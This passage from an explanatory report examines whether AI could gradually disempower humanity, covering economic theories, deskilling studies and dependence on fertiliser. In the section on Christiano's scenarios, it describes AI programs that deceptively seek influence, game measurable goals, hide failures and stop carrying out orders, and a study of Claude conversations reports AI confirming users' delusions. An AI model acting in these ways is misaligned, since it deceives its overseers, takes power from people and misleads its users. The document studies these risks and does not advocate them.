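The closest real comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and health care. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, in which a state looks after citizens who have little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The political institutions a country has before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal.

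Rentier states show that a government can become less answerable to its citizens when it needs their taxes less. They are an imperfect test of what would happen if a government needed nothing from its citizens, because they still need human soldiers, officials and workers, as every government so far has.

### How the systems affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one system's influence on another can do harm as easily as good. A healthy system could correct a failing one if, for example, voters taxed automated companies or a change in public attitudes forced governments to act. But for decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both public policy and public attitudes to smoking.

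A remedy can also shift the problem from one part of society to another. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them with taxes on AI, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The tax on AI use that *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends would give governments money to help their citizens, but it would also make government finances more like those of an oil state. Similarly, a government that regulated AI-generated culture would gain power over what its citizens could say.

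Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, used a computer simulation to model feedback of this kind. In the simulation, officials keep reacting to visible crises and neglect slower problems. They hand more decisions to AI and become less able to govern. Without safeguards, they permanently lose the ability to govern in 15 to 20 years. With safeguards such as formal ways to challenge AI decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years. If the feedback works as Sahoo assumes, weak safeguards could therefore only delay the outcome. No government has been through this process, so these time ranges are not forecasts.

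### The step to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues devote most of their paper to how people could lose influence and very little to how this would lead to extinction. They write that disempowerment would be global and permanent, that human flourishing takes substantial resources, and that extinction could therefore plausibly follow. The plain-language summary of the conference version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, also covers the step from disempowerment to extinction in a single sentence.

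Their account of the economy adds that automated industries might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or that firms might stop maintaining the supply chains people need because other customers paid better. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) turns this account into a flow chart that runs from widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people who cannot afford to survive. Chin assigns no probabilities to the steps and names loss of autonomy as the overall consequence.

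These mechanisms could cause terrible poverty without causing extinction. Eight billion people may need a large share of the world's resources to flourish, but some people could survive on very little. At half a hectare each, more than twice the cropland per person in the world today, a million people would need 5,000 square kilometres, or about one part in 30,000 of the Earth's land. For humans to go extinct this way, the automated economy would have to take even that land.

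These theories also need to explain why people would lose control permanently, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people who still have working alternatives to AI can take authority back. Kulveit and colleagues partly explain how people might lose that ability, through automated security forces and reduced economic leverage, but they mostly assume that this would happen worldwide.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares Kulveit and colleagues' theory with three kinds of disempowerment described by the philosopher Adam Bales. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Kulveit and colleagues' strongest argument is that disenfranchisement could happen. They also give a reasonable account of how incapacitation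 could follow if prices rose faster than people's incomes, but they only sketch how extinction could happen.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects companies to automate one industry after another until the industries can sustain an economy without people. In 2024 he put the chance that this leads to extinction at 50%, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination. Even people who grew their own food could die this way, because they would still need clean air and water. But the figure is his personal judgement, and he would still have to show that nobody would stop the damage in time.

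In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the point when people can no longer realistically regain control from the point when they die, which might be many years later.

### Christiano's two endings and Kasirzadeh's storm

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, predates the drift theory and includes a motive that the theory lacks. It describes two ways civilisation could fail, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

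The "whimper" scenario starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Machine learning improves a program by trial and error, so it works best when success is easy to score. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. Companies and governments would use AI to pursue the goals that are easier to measure. For a while, people could notice the worst results and correct them. Eventually the police might keep complaints down by hiding their failures, and advisers might merely convince investors that their money was changing the world. People would have grown richer in the meantime, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

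The "bang" scenario involves AI programs that seek influence. Training favors programs that perform well, and a program seeking influence would tend to perform well until it no longer needed to. Its trainers might be unable to distinguish it from a program that really pursued their aims. If many such programs were running essential services, a war or natural disaster could set off a chain of failures from which people could not recover. People could also lose control without a visible disaster. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that it was not carried out.

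When readers discussed the essay, Christiano said that the systems in the first story probably wouldn't kill people, because developers could train them not to do anything so obviously bad. He expected the more violent ending to follow, perhaps within about a year. He also thought people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

It is easier to explain how losing influence could lead to mass death in Christiano's account than in Kulveit and colleagues', because some of the programs he describes seek power and have a reason to take it from people. But this makes his ending much more like an AI takeover. Supporting his account requires evidence both that training produces influence-seeking programs and that institutions are becoming less dependent on people.

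Kasirzadeh describes a version in which institutions break down. She uses systems analysis to trace how a small disturbance spreads through connected systems and grows until it pushes the whole network past a threshold. Her example is an imaginary 2040 in which fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. In this scenario, criminals hijack household devices, including mirrors and refrigerators, and use them to attack power grids. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

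Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a government managing a long power cut needs people to believe its announcements. But Kasirzadeh chose the conditions to illustrate a mechanism, so the 40% figure is part of the scenario, not a prediction.

People living through Kasirzadeh's scenario would see public services become fragile and eventually fail. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, crime may fall and services may improve while citizens lose their say. Reliable, efficient government would therefore be evidence against the first scenario but hardly any evidence against the second.

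### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both theories model only feedback that makes matters worse, but people also notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers.

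A small model shows what is at stake. Let x be the amount of influence that people have lost. Suppose that losing influence makes it easier to lose more, at a rate a, and that people respond by winning some back, at a rate b. Then

dx/dt = (a − b)x.

If a is 10% a year and b is 4%, the loss grows by about 6% a year and doubles in roughly 12 years. If b is 12%, the loss shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues in effect argue that b falls as the loss grows, because people with less money and power are less able to resist. Jedlička expects b to rise as more people feel the damage. Nobody has measured a or b.

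Jedlička also argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A prediction that AI will take control might instead prevent that outcome by provoking a movement strong enough to change how companies and governments use AI. Jedlička calls such a break from the predicted course a *social singularity*. The warning about the ozone layer similarly helped prevent the damage it predicted.

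Kulveit and colleagues give some consideration to resistance. They propose taxes, limits on AI ownership and stronger democratic institutions, and they explain why protest might fail against automated security forces. Like Christiano in 2019, they also expect countries that hold back to lose ground to those that don't. The historical examples only partly support Jedlička. They show that people resist but not whether they succeed, and he accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect.

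His point about differences between countries is stronger. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and have different traditions of protecting workers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if every major society loses control to AI, or if those that do conquer or outcompete the rest. One large country that kept control of its own land and army could prevent a global loss of control, as long as its restraint did not leave it too weak to defend itself.

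Jedlička accepts that people could still lose control permanently, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. Resistance could also turn into violent conflict, or its defeat could entrench the existing order for decades.

### Shares and votes

Another objection is that people would own the machines. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen made this point in reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Cowen doubted that humans had ever been in control, and expected widespread ownership and competition between AI systems to act as checks and balances. Workers who lost their wages could live on dividends if they held shares in AI companies.

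Mowshowitz answers that legal ownership may not bring control, because owners who let their AI act independently would gradually outcompete those who insisted on approving every decision. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who observes that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison supports relative disempowerment, but it gives much weaker support for absolute disempowerment, because most aristocratic families remained comfortable long after they stopped running the country.

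Ownership would protect only the people who had it, and many households have little besides their wages. A government would therefore have to spread ownership widely, or pay everyone an income, before wages collapsed. People would then depend on politics to keep that protection, which would make their votes more important.

The treatment of pensioners suggests that a group can keep its influence after the economy stops needing its labour. Pensioners do little paid work and do not serve in armies, but democratic governments treat them well, partly because they vote. However, working people support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old, and human officials carry out what voters decide. In a fully automated state, perhaps nobody in power would expect to need the same protection.

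### AI that serves its users

The researcher Carl Shulman suggested in the discussion of Christiano's essay that if AI made people weaker by outthinking them, they could defend themselves with AI of their own. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to improve alignment further and to undo harms such as manipulative social media. A slow drift would therefore not last, because people would either recover control or already have lost the power to do so and soon lose nearly everything.

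Mowshowitz believes that perfectly obedient AI could still leave people powerless, because people's interests conflict with each other's. If two rival companies each have a manager in charge, either one can move faster and win customers by letting its AI take over. The other then has to follow. Both end up with roughly their original market share, and neither has a person in charge. An honest AI adviser would have recommended that each company hand over control, since doing so left it better off whatever its rival did.

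The companies could escape this trap by making an agreement that both trusted, and AI might help them negotiate it and check that neither cheated. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests and better tools for cooperation. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will improve cooperation faster than it intensifies competition. A government can impose a rule on two companies within its country, but rival states have no such authority above them. The objection is therefore weakest where military power is at stake.

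Mowshowitz concedes that people might solve the alignment problem first and then ask a trustworthy AI how to avoid gradual disempowerment. He says this could work, but worries that by then people would have taken steps they couldn't reverse.

### Slow adoption and the figures for 2026

Institutions can come to depend on AI only as fast as they adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan presents an argument he developed with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, which separates the invention of a new method from its development into useful products and its spread through society. A model can perform very well in tests without leading to a useful product, and even when it does lead to one, organisations need time to change how they work. A review on the legal site Jotwell describes this as an important part of their case against predictions of AI catastrophe.

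About a decade ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. According to Prospect magazine, it also employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. One hospital group cannot represent the whole economy, but the example shows that even widespread adoption of AI need not replace people.

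Slow adoption does not refute a theory of gradual change, because it could delay the outcome rather than prevent it. It could also change the outcome if people use the extra time to write laws, spread ownership or learn which decisions they should keep.

So far, AI has spread widely but unevenly. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses were using it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to the Census Bureau. In a McKinsey survey published in August, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit, no more than before.

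The labour market does not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. The clearest warning came in August, when the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but saw no clear drop in total employment. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests other causes.

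These figures are evidence against any claim that AI has already made human labour unnecessary, but they are much weaker evidence about the future. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, because automation makes the economy more productive while it still needs people for the remaining tasks. Wages then collapse before the last tasks are automated. One would therefore expect a healthy labour market both in the early stages of their scenario and if it never happens.

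Labour's share of GDP tests Kulveit and colleagues' economic claim more directly than unemployment does, because people can keep their jobs while a growing share of income goes to the owners of machines. The 60% they cite comes from data available in 2024, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence about AI. A lasting fall well below 60% would support their account of wages, although weaker trade unions or more powerful companies could also cause one. Such a fall would not show whether the owners still controlled their machines.

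Adoption surveys are similarly limited because a firm that uses AI to tidy up emails may count the same as one that lets AI set prices and choose suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Knowing how many firms could return to human decision-making would also help.

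## Studies of what reliance on automation does to skill and judgement

People can take work back from a machine only if they still know how to do it. Researchers have tested this by taking the machine away from doctors, pilots, programmers and schoolchildren and watching how they cope. Scores achieved with a machine's help cannot replace this test. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) review the recent evidence in *When AI performs, what remains?* and point out that a person and an AI system can do better together while the person gets worse at working alone.

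### Colonoscopy without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks anything suspicious on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish clinics installed such a system in late 2021 and switched it on only on certain days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, done on days when it was off. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the data are compatible with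 a true drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the markings search less actively when they work without them.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. For example, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably still differed in other ways. Zhou also notes that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

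Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the later examinations, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors' own performance had slipped, but a change in the patients could also explain it. Advanced adenomas are the kind most likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination stayed the same.

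In a Norwegian trial, neither experienced nor less experienced doctors were significantly worse at finding polyps after using AI than before. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The rate for the six experienced doctors stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%.

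This trial has weaknesses too. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The doctors also judged the size of the polyps by eye.

Both results could be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once doctors go back to working alone. That would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same doctors while they use AI on some days and after they stop, and compare them with doctors who never used it.

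### Airline pilots

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors, and the autopilot flies most of a typical airline journey. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. The study was small and had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it could not show that automation caused the weaknesses.

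Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found signs that pilots' manual flying skills had declined. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. But the pilots were grouped by the jobs they already had, and long-haul pilots differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, including the aircraft they fly.

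The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows why the mental tasks matter. Ice blocked the jet's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the wings lost lift. French investigators concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, although a stall warning sounded repeatedly. All 228 people on board died. The investigators also found that the two co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so they may never have learned the necessary skill, rather than having lost it.

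### Learning with and without AI

Medical educators call this failure to acquire a skill *never-skilling*. Researchers can study it more rigorously than deskilling, because they can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without a machine's help.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their usual materials. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. According to the broadcaster KQED, those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well as the control group in the exam. Because the groups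 were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the design of the tool made the difference. The main weakness is that the trial covered one subject at one school over a few sessions.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran a smaller trial with 52 mostly junior programmers, described in *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). They had to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used, and half of them had an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. In a quiz shortly afterwards, they averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had worked without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which may be how they learned.

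The programmers who let the AI write or repair their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more. These groups had as few as two members. The programmers had also chosen their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came too soon to show what they would remember a month later.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, report trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on fractions, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it got 57% right and those who had never had it got 74%. But this comparison was unfair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved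 too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the flaw by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank but was still statistically significant, with people who had used AI scoring 71% against 77% for the others. They also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could be chance. Participants earned the same whatever they scored, so some of the drop may reflect annoyance at losing the assistant.

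Other trials found benefits that lasted after students stopped using AI. In Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates could use ordinary AI tools to study an unfamiliar topic. Riva and colleagues report that these students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test and were still ahead a week later. Riva and colleagues also describe a trial in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active class.

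Some evidence also comes from workplaces. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting most. On a later task without AI, however, seniors who had used it did better than seniors who had not, while juniors showed no average gain. At another company, customer-support staff improved with an AI assistant and kept part of that improvement during outages. The assistant was trained on the best workers' chats, and other staff seem to have picked up some of those workers' methods.

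Meta-analyses have not settled whether generative AI helps people learn. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten studies of people learning to program and reports an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average could be anything from a modest harm to a sizeable benefit. Some of the studies let students use the AI during the test, which measures how well they work with it rather than what they have learned. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a larger meta-analysis, which covered 69 studies and reported a benefit of 0.7 standard deviations, for also treating performance with AI as evidence of learning.

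People learn less when AI does the part of the work that would have taught them something, at least over periods of minutes to weeks. Nobody knows how much this effect accumulates over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning but are small. Companies have data on millions of users, but they record what people produce rather than what they could do alone.

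### Judgement in 1.5 million conversations

People can also come to rely on a machine for their opinions and personal decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person believes false things, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. Because transcripts rarely show a person's real values or what they did next, the researchers measured *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these outcomes. In severe cases, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that government agents were following them, or a user might let Claude settle every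 moral question or make decisions in many areas of life.

Claude models rated each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one step of a human's rating, which is a lenient standard on such a short scale. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of the user's beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations. That would be 76,000 conversations a day for a service that handles 100 million daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for such problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

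Actual harm was harder to detect. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions as a result. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message drafted by Claude that they then regretted. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

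Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Users who had clearly acted against their values were less positive, but those who had adopted a distorted belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was distorted.

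The data cannot show what caused the rise. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have become rarer as the models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the total. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. Two new Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump, and the increase continued for months.

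The high ratings have a similar limitation, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately and had no comparison group of people who did not use AI. They could not tell whether anyone's judgement got worse over time, which is what a study of growing dependence would need to measure.

### How an isolated society can lose skills

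A society can keep a skill that most of its members lack, as long as enough people pass it on. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, tries to explain how a whole society might lose one. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, roughly 4,000 people lived there, and they had a much smaller range of tools than mainlanders. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but both had largely disappeared from the archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago.

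In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Copying is imperfect, so most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. Let α be how far a typical copy falls short, β how widely the results vary, and N the number of learners. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

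Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many learners, because the best of a thousand attempts will usually be better than the best of ten. (The 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the bell-like but lopsided curve Henrich assumed for the results.) Skill declines whenever N is below

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

Suppose α is seven times β for a fairly simple skill and nine times β for a harder one. The simple skill then needs about 620 learners to survive, and the harder one needs about 4,550. An isolated population of 4,000 would keep the simple skill and slowly lose the harder one, even if its members were as intelligent as people elsewhere. While Tasmania was joined to the mainland, its people could learn from a much larger population.

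Archaeologists and anthropologists have disputed almost every part of this account. *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read, 2006) argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited their surroundings and that hunter-gatherers develop more elaborate equipment where food is riskier to obtain. Giving up fish may have been sensible, since seals, shellfish and land animals could provide more energy for the effort. Some tools that Tasmanians lacked, such as stone axes with ground edges, seem to have reached south-eastern Australia only after the land bridge had flooded, so Tasmanians would never have had them to lose. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) added that people in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best expert available.

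Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In a 2010 comparison of ten Pacific island societies, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Studies of hunter-gatherers in other regions have often found no such link. In a 2013 laboratory experiment led by Maxime Derex, larger groups were better at preserving a complicated design for a virtual fishing net. Group size can therefore affect whether skills are preserved, but it may not explain what happened in Tasmania.

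Tasmania is also a poor precedent for extinction. Aboriginal Tasmanians lived in isolation for some 10,000 years with their simpler tools. British colonists arrived in 1803, killed many of them and brought diseases that killed many more. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today.

The model is still useful for thinking about automation because N is the number of people learning a skill, not the number alive. If α is nine times β, a skill with 100,000 learners will improve. If machines take over the work and only 1,000 people still learn it, the skill will decline, even with eight billion people alive. Books and videos give modern societies a defence that ancient Tasmanians lacked, because they let learners copy experts who have died. They work better for procedures that can be written down than for skills that depend on touch or experience.

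AI could also discourage people from learning at all. Riva and colleagues cite a 2026 model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which accurate AI advice reduces people's efforts to learn so much that the general knowledge everyone draws on declines. Like Henrich's model, it shows what could happen under certain assumptions, and nobody has yet observed this decline.

### Harmless and critical losses

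Most lost skills do no harm. Few people can shoe a horse, for example, but few need to. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, and does not count this as disempowerment. That seems right for a motorist, but the same loss could be fatal for the crew of a warship if an enemy jammed its satellite signals.

Losing a skill becomes critical when people would need that skill to notice that a system is failing, to repair the system or to do without it. It also matters how much time they would have to relearn it. The crew of Flight 447 had about four minutes to recognise the stall, which was too little time to relearn any lost skill. A town that loses its computerised library catalogue can take months to learn to manage on paper.

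The three uses of a skill also require very different numbers of people. A few thousand engineers may be enough to repair a national power grid. Everyone who supervises an automated system must be able to notice its mistakes. Doing without modern farm machinery would require millions of people who could grow food by hand, along with the land, seed and tools.

The ability to notice failures is especially important because people who lose it may not realise that they need help. The programmers who used AI fell furthest behind on finding errors, and the airline pilots struggled to recognise failed instruments. Losing skills that seem unnecessary can also weaken this ability. Hardly anyone needs long division now, but a nurse with no feel for numbers may not notice that a calculated dose is ten times too high.

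### What practice restores

Skills fade at different rates when people stop using them. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of this decline and found that performance fell by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, which fits what Casner and colleagues later saw in pilots. But people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

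Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding about recent practice suggests that flying by hand more often should help pilots with manual control, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to give them more opportunities to do so. More hand flying may do less to help pilots recognise problems. In another simulator study, from 2013, Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that they had practised many times. The pilots responded well when an emergency happened as it had in training, but much less reliably when it took them by surprise.

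In a 2018 experiment led by Annemarie Landman, pilots who had practised with unpredictable and varied problems handled a new problem better than pilots who had practised in a predictable order. The experiment involved only about 20 pilots, and because the test came soon after the training, it does not show how long the advantage lasts.

For people who learn with AI, it seems easier to prevent a loss than to produce a gain. The chatbot that gave hints in Bastani and colleagues' trial largely removed the harm, but its users did no better than pupils who had practised alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a similar pattern with feedback that discouraged people from simply taking the AI's answers. The feedback may have preserved learning, but people who received it did no better afterwards than those who had never used AI. Tests without AI may also help by giving people a reason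 to practise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming website. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite contests. The contests may have encouraged better habits or selected people who already had them.

Retraining also requires someone who can still teach. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation when satellites made it seem unnecessary, and resumed in 2015 because of worries about jamming and cyberattacks. This was fairly easy because officers on ocean-going merchant ships had never stopped learning to navigate by the stars.

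## What happens when systems people depend on fail

### Fertiliser for half the world

Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser helps to grow the food of about half of humanity, and practice cannot replace it as it can restore a lost skill. Plants need nitrogen, but most crops cannot absorb it directly from the air, which is 78% nitrogen. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure. Carl Bosch adapted the method for factories, which now get most of their hydrogen from natural gas and coal.

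The most widely used estimate comes from Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*. They compared the actual population with the number of people that farmers could have fed without the Haber-Bosch process, and concluded that 48% of people depended on it. A hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. Erisman et al. assumed that other improvements, such as better seeds, would have raised productivity by 20% anyway. A rough version of the calculation is

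1 − (1.9 × 1.2) / 4.3 ≈ 0.47.

The answer depends on that 20%, which nobody can observe. If other improvements would have raised productivity by 50%, the share falls to 34%.

The engineers Paolo Gabrielli and Lorenzo Rosa reach a similar result by a different method in Rural 21's *Producing nitrogen fertiliser with net-zero CO₂ emissions*. They start with the fertiliser each country uses, subtract the nitrogen lost in fields and between farm and plate, and divide the rest by what people eat. They find that synthetic fertiliser fed 3.8 billion people in 2019, about half the world. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) is based on the assumption that the share has stayed at 48% since 2008, so it doesn't independently confirm these results.

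Older methods could not quickly replace synthetic fertilizer. Peas and beans add nitrogen to the soil, but Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) points out that in late nineteenth-century western Europe they yielded less than half as much as cereals. Manure only recycles nitrogen, and much of the nitrogen in today's manure came from synthetic fertilizer. The population has grown to a size that depends on this technology, which is the trap that Butler's treatise described for steam power.

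Even so, 48% is not the share of people who would die without fertiliser. Only about a fifth of the nitrogen in synthetic fertiliser ends up in food that people eat, according to Gabrielli and Rosa, and the median person eats 84 grams of protein a day when about 50 would be enough. In a shortage, people could waste less and eat grain that now goes to animals, though the poorest might not get any of the food this frees up.

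This slack is one reason a century of dependence has not brought disaster. Another is that many factories in many countries make ammonia, and they can use different raw materials, so no single fault stops them all. The weak point is trade, since 1.78 billion people eat food grown with imported fertiliser, or with fertiliser made using imported gas.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 tested that weak point. In June, about 100 days into the crisis, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) said that 20% to 30% of the world's fertiliser exports normally pass through the strait (Food Ingredients First, *Strait of Hormuz crisis*). About 38% of nitrogen fertiliser is exported, so if the strait normally carries the same share of nitrogen exports as of all fertiliser exports, the closure threatened roughly 8% to 11% of the world's nitrogen fertiliser. The price of urea,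 a common nitrogen fertiliser, reached its highest level since 2022 (World Bank, *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies*), and some farmers used less.

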